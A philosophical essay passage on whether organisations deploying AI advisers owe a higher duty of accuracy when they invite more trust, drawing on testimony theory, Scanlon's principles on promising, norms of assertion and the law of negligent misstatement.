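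The assurance view can also account for the stakes. Nickel describes a case in which Henrik wonders whether some leftovers are safe to eat. A machine that reads Serena's mind could show him that she believes they are, but that may not be enough for him, because he has just had food poisoning and wants more certainty than she does. If Serena *tells* him that the leftovers are safe, she can take his standards into account, and on the version of the view that Nickel draws from Hinchman's later work, doing so is part of what she takes responsibility for. A clinic that addresses patients on blood thinners would then be vouching that its answers are good enough for those patients. It couldn't establish this from an average error rate across all health questions.

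Maitra and Nolan also object to the idea that an assurance moves responsibility from the listener to the speaker. In their example, Betsy tells Irene about a short cut on the way from Canberra to Sydney. Irene passes this on to Dean, who is driving, and they get lost. If Dean knows nothing about Betsy, "But Betsy told me" is a feeble excuse. Irene has a much better one if she can add that Betsy has always given her good directions. If Betsy had taken on responsibility just by speaking, Irene's first excuse should have been a better one.

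Moran can answer this example because he holds that a speaker can take on responsibility for a fact only if both sides assume she has the knowledge and reliability to do so. But this also means that an invitation to trust depends on more than the speaker's willingness to be blamed.

### When the assurance is empty

Speakers sometimes lie or don't know what they are talking about. Faulkner (2021), in *The presumption of assurance*, calls this the problem of empty assurance. A liar presents herself as accountable for the truth just as an honest speaker does, so a listener who recognises the assurance can't tell from it whether to believe her. If the listener needs evidence that she is honest, that evidence seems to supply the whole reason to believe her.

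Faulkner replies that trust gives the listener a reason to believe the speaker. A listener who trusts a speaker presumes that she is honest and competent, and can do so without first collecting evidence. If the presumption is true and the speaker knows what she is talking about, the listener's reason justifies the belief. If the presumption is false, the listener has only what Faulkner calls a rationalizing reason. The belief is then reasonable from the listener's perspective, but it is unjustified and probably false.

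*Can Trust Itself Ground a Reason to Believe the Trusted?* (Hinchman, 2012) had attacked an earlier version of Faulkner's theory, in which a listener's trust could itself be a reason to believe the speaker. Hinchman agrees that trusting people can make them more truthful. But he compares this to an electric clock with a loose cord, which keeps time only while somebody holds the cord at the right angle. The evidence of the time is what the clock shows, given that it is working, and not the hand on the cord. Likewise, trust can at best make a speaker reliable, and her reliability is the reason to believe her. If trust were itself a reason, listeners could give themselves a reason to believe anybody just by deciding to trust them.

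Faulkner's distinction between the two kinds of reason partly answers this objection, since under it trust cannot justify a belief when the speaker has no knowledge to pass on. Nickel describes a different reply. Speakers know that listeners may later ask for their reasons, so they try to say only what they can support. That makes them more reliable, and listeners who understand this have some extra reason to believe them.

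Nickel, however, doubts that this is enough and cites Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who was exposed in 2011 for basing much of his work on fraudulent data. Accountability had not made Stapel reliable, even though he had excellent training, publications in vetted journals and a reputation to protect. Colleagues who had no part in the fraud believed what he told them. Nickel concludes that where standards are high, as in science, people should rely less on assurances and more on independent checks. Medicine is presumably such a field, but most patients are less able to check a drug interaction than Stapel's colleagues were to check his data, so if somebody has to do the checking, it will have to be the clinic.

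The two sides therefore agree that an invitation can't make an unreliable source worth believing. Suppose the clinic puts its name on the adviser without testing it. The invitation makes it reasonable for patients to trust it, but the clinic has no grounds to vouch for the adviser's answers. Even patients who get correct answers have some cause for complaint. Faulkner observes that people feel let down when they learn that a speaker only made a lucky guess, even if no harm was done.

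### Why it is wrong to let someone down

So far the argument has mostly been about when a listener's belief is reasonable. In his work on promises, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers an explanation of why it is morally wrong to let that listener down.

In an example of Scanlon's described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two strangers from different societies stand on opposite banks of a river, and each has lost a hunting weapon that landed at the other's feet. Scanlon thinks they can make promises to each other, though many theories imply that they can't because they share no custom of promising. If one of them gets his weapon back by leading the other to expect the same, and then walks off, he wrongs the other man, not an institution.

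Scanlon's explanation is a set of principles about leading other people to expect things. The simplest is Principle M, which Lee reproduces in *Scanlon's Principle M*. It forbids manipulating people into doing something by leading them to expect a return you don't intend to give, if you can foresee that they will suffer a significant loss.

Principle F, for fidelity, is more demanding. Van Roojen's *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe* sets out its conditions. Suppose Ann intentionally leads Ben to expect that she will do something. She knows he wants to be assured of this, aims to assure him, and has good reason to think she has succeeded. If both of them know all this, and each knows that the other knows it, Ann must do what she led him to expect unless Ben releases her or she has a special justification. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises*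 (2023) notes two differences from Scanlon's other principles. Those would let Ann warn or compensate Ben instead of doing what he expects, but Principle F would not. Principle F also applies even if Ben has done nothing in response.

Scanlon defends Principle F on the grounds that people have strong reasons to want assurance and speakers can easily avoid giving it. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, gives the example of a mother who asks her son to promise to look after his younger brother on a trip abroad. She wants some peace of mind, but mainly wants the boy to be safe. If the son isn't sure he can manage it, he only has to say so. Likewise, a clinic can say that it hasn't tested its adviser on drug interactions, and it loses very little by saying so compared with what a patient could lose by assuming that it has.

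### From promises to facts

Scanlon's principles concern expectations about what the speaker will do. Whether a painkiller is dangerous with a blood thinner doesn't depend on anything the clinic does, so it isn't obvious that the principles cover the adviser's answers. Brown, in *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations*, uses an official weather forecast to distinguish expecting an event from expecting someone to act. Someone who hears the forecast may expect a storm, and may also expect the government to open its storm shelters if the storm comes.

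A clinic's invitation creates both sorts of expectation. The patient expects the two drugs to be safe together because the adviser said so. She also expects the clinic to keep testing the adviser, fix the faults it finds, and withdraw the adviser if it can't fix them. Principle F can apply to the second expectation because it concerns what the clinic will do. The principle would then require what a duty of accuracy requires, which is that the clinic take care, not that every answer be true.

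The museum's visitor has the same kind of claim under Principle F, which doesn't require any loss, but not under Principle M, because nobody loses much by getting the date of a painting wrong. Both principles are harder to apply to the text box, because the company never tried to assure anyone or to get anything from its visitors by deceit. But Thomsen explains that Scanlon also thinks it wrong to lead people *negligently* into false expectations about your conduct when those expectations matter to them. That could apply to a company whose careless design gives strangers the impression that someone has checked the medical answers.

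According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elinor Mason argues that a promise is just one way of inducing people to trust you, and that breaking it does the same harm as misleading them with a lie. If she is right, promises and statements of fact don't need separate treatment. Critics of theories like Scanlon's object that these theories blur the difference between promising something and merely advising or warning someone. That is a serious problem for a theory of promises, but a smaller one here, because an AI adviser does little besides give advice.

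Other critics find theories like Scanlon's circular. They argue that you expect me to keep my promise because I am obliged to, but under these theories I am obliged to only because you expect it. This objection is weaker in the clinic's case, because patients have other reasons to expect care, such as the clinic's doctors and its licence to practise. They would expect it even if they had never thought about the clinic's obligations.

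Brown defends a related principle for government agencies. If an agency has taken on responsibility for a decision and has led people to expect a certain decision, they are justified in thinking it ought to make that decision, and it has at least a provisional obligation to do so. A public hospital that offers a health adviser comes close to meeting these conditions. A private company with a general assistant meets them only by analogy, because nobody has given it responsibility for anyone's health. It may, however, have assumed some responsibility by offering to help with anything.

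Katherine Hawley's account, which ties trust to commitment, handles statements of fact more directly. On her view, trustworthy people avoid unmet commitments, so they have to be careful about taking on new ones as well as diligent about keeping the ones they have. A pharmacist who tells you that two drugs are safe together commits herself to being right. If she is wrong, she breaks that commitment as soon as she speaks, whereas someone who makes a promise has until the agreed time to keep it. On this account, a clinic that can't find out how often its adviser is wrong should not put its name on the page.

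Hawley's account is weaker on the text box. A company that commits itself to nothing can't break a commitment, so it could count as perfectly trustworthy even if a stranger using its model receives advice to mix two dangerous drugs. Anyone who thinks the company has still done something wrong needs a further principle, such as Scanlon's on negligence or a plain duty to avoid harm. Hawley and Scanlon show how an invitation could create an obligation, but neither shows that a stronger invitation calls for greater accuracy.

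### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

In all of these theories, the speaker is a person or a body made up of people. Hinchman defines telling as something that requires intentions, and says that memory and eyesight don't tell us things, even though we rely on them. A chatbot is partly like the passer-by who gives you the time and partly like the watch.

Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue in *AI Assertion* that the language models they consider can't make assertions. They require that an asserter's outputs have the function of describing the world and that, because assertion is a social practice with rules, the people who deal with the asserter can sanction it. A model that has only learned to continue text fails the first requirement. A model further trained to give correct answers may meet the first but still fails the second. A person caught in a falsehood loses credibility and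 perhaps a job. A user can scold a chatbot and get an apology, but it is hard to name a comparable loss for the chatbot. Some chatbots now keep notes about a user between conversations, so a rebuke may change what that user hears next time, but that looks more like correcting a record than punishing someone.

In *Chatting with Bots*, Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne accept that such objections carry weight but see good reasons to treat chatbots' answers as assertions. People ask chatbots questions, take the replies as claims about the world and argue with them. Williams and Bayne propose an intermediate category, proto-assertion, modeled on how children come to assert things.

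The comparison with children helps show who is answerable. If a four-year-old gives a visitor wrong directions, the visitor can hardly hold her to account. But if her father had said, "Ask her, she knows the way," the visitor would have a complaint against him, whether or not the child's words counted as a full assertion. Similarly, if a company offers patients a chatbot, calls it a trusted source of health information, and the chatbot misinforms them, the patients have a complaint against the company.

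In *The Testimony Gap*, Robert Sparrow and Gene Flenady take the stricter view that a machine's outputs can justify a belief only where some person accepts responsibility for them. They argue that asserting something is an act, and that whoever does it must be able to answer for it. If machines can't be responsible for what they do, they can't be responsible for what they say either. A thermometer seems to be a counterexample, since it can give you a good reason to wear a coat although nobody has vouched for today's reading. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that somebody vouched for the thermometer by making it properly and selling it as accurate. If that is enough, a chatbot's answers could justify belief too, provided that somebody vouched for the chatbot in the same way.

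According to Fintan Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, published in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, a chatbot's outputs are strictly speaking meaningless. On this view, users make believe that the outputs mean something, and can learn about the world by doing so, much as scientists learn from instruments. A company shouldn't be able to escape its obligations on the ground that nobody really said anything. A flight simulator is also make-believe, but a manufacturer that sells one to train pilots is answerable if it teaches them the wrong way to recover from a stall.

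Ori Freiman has proposed the term "AI-testimony" for outputs that state something, reach the user without a person being directly involved, and seem to the user like something a person would say. The term lets researchers study how people learn from chatbots without first deciding whether chatbots have intentions, but it doesn't settle who is to blame for a wrong answer. No person is *directly* involved when the clinic's adviser replies to a patient at midnight, but people at the clinic decided to use it.

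The company's obligation therefore doesn't depend on whether chatbots can make assertions. A clinic can make them, and it has done so by putting its name and the word "trusted" on the page. If chatbots can assert things too, patients are hearing from an additional speaker, but the clinic has still made its own statements.

### Dividing the duty

What does the clinic vouch for? Butlin and Viebahn discuss the possibility that people use AI systems to make assertions on their behalf, as a company does through a spokesperson. If the adviser speaks for the clinic like this, the clinic makes a false statement whenever the adviser gets something wrong. An advantage of this view is that each misled patient has someone to complain to about the answer itself. But a spokesperson usually knows what the company wants to say, whereas nobody at the clinic has read the adviser's answer or formed a view on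 it. Williams and Bayne don't think the spokesperson comparison solves the problem.

The clinic seems to vouch for the adviser as a whole rather than for each answer. It tells patients that they can reasonably rely on the answers, and it needs grounds for saying so. One wrong answer doesn't show that the clinic has broken its word. But if six patients in a hundred get wrong answers and the clinic never checked the adviser's accuracy, all hundred have a complaint, including the ninety-four who got correct answers.

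This also helps with what philosophers call the responsibility gap, the worry that no one may be responsible for an AI's mistake. People can be responsible for putting a system with a known or discoverable error rate in front of patients, even if no one could have foreseen a particular error. Nobody at the developer foresaw that the model would call this painkiller safe, nobody at the clinic wrote the sentence, and the model can't be held responsible. But anyone who tested the model could have learned roughly how many mistakes to expect.

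When the developer and the deployer are different companies, the invitation usually comes from the deployer. The patient may never have heard of the developer, which made any claims about the model's accuracy to the clinic, not to her. On Hinchman's account, she at most overheard those claims. Nickel is more generous to overhearers. He suspects that people hesitate to question a speaker who wasn't addressing them because it would be intrusive, not because they lack the right to rely on what they heard. Even so, the patient's first complaint is against the clinic.

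The clinic can then take the matter up with the developer. Nickel notes that when a speaker got the information from somebody else, the demand for reasons can extend to that source. A developer that misled the clinic about the error rate has wronged it by the same standards as any other speaker, and could foresee that the harm would fall on patients. If the developer advertises its own name on the clinic's page, or sells an assistant directly to the public, it has also invited the patients' trust and owes them accuracy for that reason.

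But the clinic can't simply pass its own duty on to the developer. Like Irene in the car, it needs a record to point to, and "the developer told us it was accurate" is worth about as much as "Betsy told me". The clinic's record should come from tests on the sort of questions its patients ask. If the tests turn up a fault that only the developer can repair, the clinic can still press for a repair, switch to another model, or stop offering that kind of advice.

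Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so that anyone can download and run the models. Such a developer may never learn that a clinic has put its model in a patient portal, and it may have said nothing about medicine. It has invited very little trust from the patients and has little chance to fix what goes wrong, so nearly all of the duty that comes from the invitation falls on the clinic. The developer may still have a duty not to release something dangerous, but that duty would come from the harm it could foresee rather than from inviting trust.

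If Butlin and Viebahn are right, a patient gains nothing by holding the model to account, and a clinic that blames it is blaming the one party that can't make amends. This would be true even of a model that developers have trained to check its answers and admit doubt, though it is natural to call such a model conscientious. Later systems may meet the conditions for assertion. The clinic would then share its duty with the system but still bear it, just as a hospital answers for the doctors it employs even though they also answer for themselves.

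## Whether more invited trust means a higher standard

Inviting trust can create an obligation, but inviting more trust may not make that obligation stricter. If you borrow a book, you should return it, and promising three times to return it doesn't change what you owe. Likewise, the clinic and the company with the text box may both have the same duty as anyone who tells people things, even though only the clinic has put its name to the answers.

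### One rule for every speaker

Philosophers of language use the term "norm of assertion" for a rule that binds everyone who states something as a fact. In the best-known version, from Timothy Williamson, you should state something only if you know it. Benton's *Expert Opinion and Second-Hand Knowledge* lists several rivals, including one that requires the statement to be true and one that requires it to be reasonable for the speaker to believe. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* explains, Williamson thinks the norm is part of what asserting is, just as the rules of chess are part of what playing chess is.

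Such a norm doesn't obviously allow for degrees. A chess bishop moves diagonally whether the game is in a park or at a world championship. Similarly, a speaker either knows a fact or doesn't, and Williamson's rule takes no account of how confident she sounds or which institution she represents. The versions about reasonable belief look more flexible, because one person can have better reasons than another. But each sets a minimum standard, and none raises it for a speaker who invites more trust. Hinchman ties telling closely to trust, but *Assertion and Testimony* still suggests one rule for everybody, that you should assert something only when you could give a possible listener adequate grounds for believing it.

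On this view, the model's record must meet the same standard whether the clinic or the company is answering questions about drugs, and if it falls short, neither should answer them.

This isn't enough to establish a flat duty of accuracy, however. Williamson's rule requires speakers to have knowledge, but it doesn't imply that knowledge is always enough. Benton points out that someone can accept the rule and still think that some conversations demand more, such as certainty. *The knowledge norm of assertion* also treats the norm as independent of morality, so a person can follow it while stating a known fact out of cruelty, or break it by telling a lie that saves a life. The clinic's duty to its patients is moral, so it could grow with the trust the clinic invites even if the norm of assertion stayed the same.

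### The doctor who had not seen the scans

Jennifer Lackey rejects the idea that knowing something is always enough to justify asserting it. *Expert Assertion and Knowledge* (Bird and Hills, 2024) reprints her main example. Derek's oncologist, Matilda, orders an ultrasound and an MRI for his severe abdominal pain. The results arrive on Matilda's day off, so Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them. Just before Derek's appointment, Nancy has time to tell Matilda that he has pancreatic cancer, but not to explain the diagnosis. Matilda then tells Derek that he has pancreatic cancer.

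Lackey thinks Matilda knows Derek has cancer, because the diagnosis is correct and Nancy is reliable, but still shouldn't have flatly told him so. An oncologist ought to be able to explain, at least in part, why she has settled on this disease and not another, and Matilda can't. Someone who wasn't speaking as an expert would have no such duty.

If Lackey is right, the standard does rise for people who speak as experts, and a clinic that passes on a model's answers looks rather like Matilda. But the higher standard requires Matilda to explain her diagnosis. Nothing in the example suggests that the diagnosis should have been more likely to be true. Carter and Gordon (2011) similarly say in *Norms of Assertion* that the debate has mostly been about how much support a speaker needs, and they think Lackey's cases call for a kind of understanding instead. So the example gives the clinic a reason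 to have someone available to explain the adviser's answers, and a weaker reason to cut its errors from six in a hundred to one.

Some critics deny that Matilda knows the diagnosis, because she is relying only on a student's word. Lackey later changed Nancy from a student to a "very competent colleague", which answers most of that objection. Benton replies that the example depends on whether Derek wanted any qualified oncologist to look at his results or wanted Matilda's own opinion. If he wanted Matilda's, she misleads him by presenting Nancy's opinion as her own.

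Benton then changes one detail by putting Nancy in the room during the appointment. Matilda knows only what she knew before, but most of the discomfort goes away because Nancy can answer Derek's questions. Benton concludes that how Matilda got her knowledge was never the problem. The change also suggests that patients like Derek are entitled to have someone answer for the diagnosis, and that it doesn't much matter which doctor does. A pharmacist on call might do the same for the clinic's patients.

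Bird and Hills go further and deny that experts have any special duty of this kind. In one of their examples, a laboratory sends a haematologist only the result of a straightforward blood test, because repeating the analysis would waste her time. She tells the patient that he is anaemic, and nobody would object. Scientists who lead large teams announce results they haven't checked, and they could hardly work otherwise. Lackey's rule also has the absurd result that Matilda may tell Derek that Nancy knows he has cancer, and that whatever Nancy knows is true, but not that he has cancer.

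Bird and Hills accept that listeners sometimes have a right to feel cheated. In another of Lackey's examples, a NASA manager neglects his job of monitoring the space shuttle, then tells a congressional committee why Challenger broke up, based on a brief word from a co-worker. Bird and Hills compare him with an engineer who mentions the same cause in passing, also on her colleagues' word, while testifying about nuclear reactors. They think only the manager lets the committee down, because it had called him to use his expertise on that question. They suspect that their relaxed view of Matilda comes from living with a national health service. A patient who pays a specialist's fees may expect the specialist's personal attention, while patients in their system mainly expect somebody competent to have done the work.

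This concession matters more for AI than the argument it belongs to. If Bird and Hills are right, an expert's status alone doesn't raise the standard, but the expectations in a relationship can. A clinic has a good deal of control over those expectations because it writes the page that patients read.

### Expectations on both sides

In *Assertion* (2015), Sanford Goldberg argues that every speaker needs adequate grounds, but that what counts as adequate depends partly on what speaker and listener both take for granted, including what the listener needs and how good the information on the subject is likely to be. Similarly, the rule "drive at a safe speed" applies to all drivers but requires a lower speed on ice. A single norm of assertion can therefore require stronger grounds in some situations than in others.

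This account fits the museum well, because visitors assume a curator has checked what the guide tells them about the paintings, and the museum knows they assume it. With the text box, the company and the visitor have no shared expectation that could set a standard. The company thinks anybody can see the word "experimental", while a visitor may think that something that explains so patiently must know medicine. Under the scaling claim, the standard depends on what a reasonable user would gather from the whole presentation, so the company can't rely on its own private view of what the label meant.

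Shared expectations can also fall. If everyone came to regard chatbots as hopeless on medicine, a standard based only on expectations would allow companies to give careless medical advice, so something besides expectations has to prevent it.

### Who does the checking

The arguments for scaling so far have supported better explanations or living up to expectations, but an argument about checking bears more directly on accuracy. A speaker and a listener usually share the work of catching errors. A pharmacist who says "I think so, but have a look at the leaflet" leaves part of that work to the customer. If she says "No need to look it up", he puts the leaflet away and won't catch a mistake he might otherwise have caught. She then has to make fewer mistakes, or check the leaflet herself, to keep him as safe as he would have been with the first answer.

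One objection is that patients may not have been good at checking the advice anyway. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that the usual advice to lay people about choosing between experts, such as looking for financial interests, takes expertise to apply properly. If patients could never have caught the adviser's errors, the clinic took nothing from them by discouraging them from trying. But a patient can phone a pharmacist instead of judging the pharmacology herself. If the pharmacist disagrees with the adviser, she may not know who is right, but she knows not to take the pills yet. A clinic that makes the call seem unnecessary therefore takes away a working check.

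The argument counts only the invitations that change what people do, which brings the scaling claim awkwardly close to the view that the duty depends on actual reliance. But a company can't observe reliance before it launches a product, so it has to go by the effect it should expect its presentation to have. Judging by the experiments described earlier, the long explanations in the text box may add more to the company's duty than the clinic's name adds to the clinic's.

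### Careless speech

All these arguments start from someone a speaker has addressed. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, start instead from damage to shared knowledge, which makes their argument the strongest rival to the scaling claim for AI. They call an answer to a factual question "careless speech" if it seems authoritative or factual but contains a plain error, leaves out vital context, draws on a single school of thought, expresses no doubt where it should, or cites a source that doesn't support it.

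Wachter and colleagues give an example from December 2023. A user asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot why prosecutors had indicted Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister. Nobody had ever indicted him, but the chatbot described a political scandal. It had confused Johnson with Donald Trump, and it linked to a newspaper article about the two men's separate troubles. The researchers worry more about subtler mistakes that only an expert would notice.

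A person who believes such an answer suffers what Wachter and colleagues call the harm of being misinformed. Other harms build up over time as people repeat the mistakes and developers train later models on text that contains them. Majority accounts of history may crowd out minority ones, and filters meant to block hateful text may stop a model from discussing a genocide. Wachter and colleagues compare these harms to environmental damage, which is also hard to trace to a particular injured person. A factory must limit what it puts into a river whether or not it has told anyone that the water is clean. By the same reasoning, a company owes accuracy even to people who have never used its chatbot, and the museum's wrong date does some harm even if the visitor soon forgets it.

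The legal duty they propose would apply to companies that provide general or specialised models, and to commercial products built on them. These companies would have to take steps to align answers with reliable evidence, and to draw on a range of sources instead of repeating the most common claim. They would also have to report on this work to public institutions and civil society, and consult local people on contentious subjects, so that no company or government decides alone what counts as true. The duty would be to minimise careless speech and, despite the paper's title, would not require companies to guarantee that every answer is true.

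This duty applies only if an answer invites some trust, but it doesn't get stricter when a company invites more. An answer counts as careless speech only if an average user would reasonably take it as true, given its form and content. That normally includes a factual claim with no sign of doubt, but not a poem or an obvious joke. Once an answer reads as a statement of fact, presenting it under a clinic's name doesn't raise the standard.

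This condition is in some tension with the reason for the duty. Suppose a chatbot gives a false answer with a clear warning that it may be wrong, and somebody copies the answer onto a website without the warning. The copied answer does as much damage to shared knowledge as it would if the chatbot had sounded certain. If the duty is meant to prevent cumulative harm, it should probably cover some answers that did not invite trust.

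There is also some doubt about how large the harm is. Wachter and colleagues say nobody could yet fully describe it, so their argument depends partly on a forecast. They were writing about the chatbots of 2023 and early 2024. Many newer ones search for sources before they answer, which may reduce some of the faults but, as the Bing example shows, can leave others.

The duty to minimise careless speech leaves room for a higher standard, because Wachter and colleagues also say that the public's interest in truth has to be balanced against companies' economic interests. That balance will require less than the most a company could do, whereas if "minimise" meant reducing careless speech as far as anyone can, every company would already owe its utmost and the clinic couldn't owe more. A clinic that has asked its patients to rely on it may therefore have a reason to do more than the balance requires,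 and a misled patient has a complaint of her own, besides the one she shares with the rest of the public.

### Trust that nobody invited

People often trust AI systems without being invited to. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues observe in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that users bring very different knowledge and attitudes to a chatbot. Some see it as a machine, while others treat it as a person and tend to trust it more for that reason. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, for example, decided that the company's LaMDA model was conscious. If a company's duty of accuracy depends on the trust it invites, that duty seems to give no protection to people whose trust was uninvited.

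But a company can't ignore a misunderstanding it knows is common. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, quotes the philosopher Mikkel Gerken's guideline that experts speaking outside their own field should qualify what they say if listeners are likely to take it for expert testimony, or could reasonably do so. An economist who gives views on vaccines at a medical conference should mention being an economist, even if nobody asks. Likewise, if the company learns that visitors treat its text box as a doctor and does nothing, its silence is hard to tell from an invitation.

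That reply covers the mistakes reasonable people make, but not those of someone who believes the text box is an oracle. A duty of accuracy that grows with invited trust does little to protect that person, so whatever the company owes them must depend on how dangerous the answers are.

### The people who trust most

The people who trust a chatbot most may also be the ones its errors hurt most, such as a frightened patient who can't sleep or a teenager with nobody else to ask. A test based on a reasonable user seems meant for someone calmer and better informed.

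But what counts as reasonable depends on the audience. The clinic's page is for people who are ill, many of them old or worried, and a reasonable patient will rely on a reassuring answer more than a healthy adult would. DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, argues that experts who pronounce on matters outside their field abuse their authority because they neglect the vulnerability of novices. A clinic would do something similar if it knew that its patients couldn't judge the adviser and exploited that to seem more dependable. On this reading, the same words invite more trust when the clinic addresses them to people less able to resist them.

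The reply works less well for a general assistant, which isn't aimed at any particular group. Its developer can foresee that some users will be children or seriously ill, but most won't be, so a standard based on the average reasonable user will leave them out. The developer has to take account of these people because it can foresee that they will come to harm, however much or little trust the assistant's presentation invites.

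### Looking unreliable on purpose

If inviting more trust creates a stricter duty of accuracy, a company could weaken its duty by making its AI look unreliable. It could label the model "experimental" without changing it and let it keep answering medical questions.

Wachter and colleagues reprint the notices that companies were using in 2023. Google called its chatbot, Bard, "your creative and helpful collaborator", and also warned that Bard was "an experiment" that might give inaccurate responses. Wachter and colleagues think users easily miss such warnings. This is the best reply to the objection, because invited trust depends on the whole presentation, and a small warning at the bottom of the page does little to offset calling the chatbot a helpful collaborator at the top. The company would have to actually make users trust the answers less, and it would probably lose some of those users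 as a result.

If a company looks shabby enough that visitors check everything they read in its text box, it has done what the scaling claim requires, and it seems unfair to say it has escaped its duty of accuracy. But the objection still applies to visitors who don't check, so there must be some errors that a company can't excuse by looking shabby.

### When a good system gets too little trust

Users can also trust too little. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, warn that people who distrust a capable assistant may miss its benefits. The scaling claim seems to make this worse, since it gives companies a reason to undersell good products. If the clinic's adviser were excellent on drug interactions but the clinic's lawyers had it call itself a toy, some patients would ignore its correct warnings.

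In her 2012 article *Trustworthiness*, Karen Jones argues that people who are trustworthy in the fullest sense both come through when others count on them and signal where others can count on them, so that people know whom to ask about what. A plumber who is good with boilers but bad with drains should tell customers both facts. By this measure, a clinic falls short if it hides either the strengths or the weaknesses of its adviser.

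In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt apply a similar idea to AI. They argue that to deserve reliance, a system must be accurate and also show the limits of its competence when the user is deciding whether to rely on it. A general disclaimer or an occasional refusal isn't enough. They also say the system should tell users what to do about a limitation, such as which claim to check before acting on it, and shouldn't drop the warning just because a user asks for reassurance. Users should be able to see what evidence supports a claim and to challenge it.

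Signals can be misleading. Manzini and colleagues cite research in which human-like behaviour may win people's trust despite low reliability. A patient can't judge from an adviser's friendly manner whether its advice on drug interactions is good, so friendliness shouldn't count as the kind of signal Karen Jones has in mind.

Her idea improves the scaling claim by letting the invitation to trust vary by subject. The clinic can tell patients that the adviser is dependable on preparing for a scan, but that they should ask a pharmacist before combining drugs. It then owes patients greater accuracy on scans, where it has asked for their trust, and it can offer that help without presenting the adviser as a toy. The scaling claim alone can't explain why the clinic should tell patients about the adviser's strengths. The reason is that the adviser could do good for patients who believed it.

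### A floor and an addition

The objections repeatedly involve people whose claim to accuracy can't be explained by an invitation to trust, such as the visitor with the blood thinner or a reader who comes across a copied error. The scaling claim is easiest to defend if a separate duty covers them. Everyone who offers the public a system that states facts owes a minimum level of accuracy, which depends on the harm that wrong answers could foreseeably do to users and to shared knowledge. This minimum can be higher for drugs than for paintings, but inviting less trust doesn't lower it. A company that leads reasonable users to expect more than the minimum owes them more on the subjects where it has raised their expectations. That includes enough accuracy to replace any checks it has discouraged, and someone who can answer for what the system says.

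Those who favour a flat duty can accept the floor and still reject the addition. They can say the museum was at fault for presenting the guide as an expert but not for getting a date wrong, since a text box could have made the same mistake blamelessly. The museum could then correct its fault by taking down the sign. In practice the two sides largely agree here, because the scaling claim also lets the museum choose between better answers and a more modest sign. They differ over a visitor who has already believed the guide. If the sign was the only fault, changing it is enough, but if the museum owed her a carefully checked date, it should also find the right one and tell her if it can still reach her. The second answer seems closer to how people treat a human guide who got something wrong, though they would forgive a museum for not contacting every visitor about a ten-year error in a painting's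 date.

How much invited trust adds to the duty of accuracy depends on the subject. For the question about the painting, the minimum standard is so low that nearly all of the museum's duty comes from the trust it invites. For the question about the painkiller and the blood thinner, the minimum may already be so high that the clinic's name adds little, and a company that can't meet it shouldn't answer the question through its text box.

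## How the law ties care in statements to reliance

If the clinic's adviser misleads a patient, she may be right to complain and still have no case in court. Unless she has a contract that covers the point, she will usually have to sue for negligence and show that the clinic owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her loss. For a long time, courts applied these rules to careless acts and hardly ever to careless words. Lawyers call the branch that now covers words negligent misstatement, or negligent misrepresentation, and a claimant can win under it only if she relied on what the speaker said.

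### Why courts were slow to punish careless words

In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that a manufacturer could owe compensation to a stranger who fell ill from a contaminated bottle of ginger beer. But someone who lost money by believing a careless statement still needed a contract with the speaker or proof of fraud to get compensation. Lawyers traced this rule to *Derry v Peek* (1889), in which the directors of a tram company told investors that it was entitled to run steam trams. They thought the required official consent was a formality. The consent never came, the company failed, and an investor who sued the directors lost because the directors had believed their statement.

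The law had decent reasons to be cautious about imposing liability for careless statements. *Negligent Misrepresentation*, a chapter on the law of Arizona, points out that the case for liability is less compelling for negligent words than for deliberate fraud, which obviously needs deterring. Even careful people say things at parties that they would check if consulted professionally. Any number of people can also act on the same statement, whereas a bottle of ginger beer can poison only those who drink it.

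Cardozo (1931) gave the classic statement of this worry in *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche*. A New York accounting firm had certified a rubber importer's balance sheet and supplied 32 copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders. The importer had falsified its books and was insolvent. Ultramares, which had lent it money relying on the certificate, sued the accountants. Cardozo, the chief judge, refused to hold them liable to Ultramares for mere negligence, because a single mistake could then leave them owing unpredictable sums to people they had never heard of.

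### A bank reference given "without responsibility"

English law changed with *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, which the House of Lords decided in 1963. In August 1958, the advertising agency Hedley Byrne was considering a contract for the manufacturer Easipower, under which the agency would have to pay the bills if Easipower didn't. The agency asked its bank to find out whether Easipower was financially sound, and the bank telephoned Easipower's bank, Heller and Partners.

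Campbell's *The Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller* reprints Heller's note of the call. Heller replied that Easipower was "considered good for its normal business engagements", and that the bank didn't believe it would take on commitments it couldn't meet. At the time, Easipower had an overdraft of nearly £54,000 and depended on Heller's lending to survive. Easipower later went into liquidation, and the agency lost about £17,000. Heller, a secured creditor, recovered everything it was owed.

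The trial judge thought Heller had been careless because it hadn't made plain that its reference was very guarded. But he and the Court of Appeal held that the bank owed the agency no duty of care. The House of Lords disagreed with them about the law. Designing Buildings' *Hedley Byrne & Co Ltd v Heller & Partners Ltd* quotes a law report's summary of the new rule, which applies when someone is asked for information in the course of business and "a reasonable man so asked would know that he was being trusted", or that the person asking was relying on his skill or judgment. If he chooses to answer without clearly showing that he accepts no responsibility, he has to take care.

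This is close to the test for invited trust, except that the Lords looked at what a reasonable speaker would realise rather than what a reasonable user would believe. The two usually give the same result, but they can differ if a company has good reason to know that its users have misunderstood a label.

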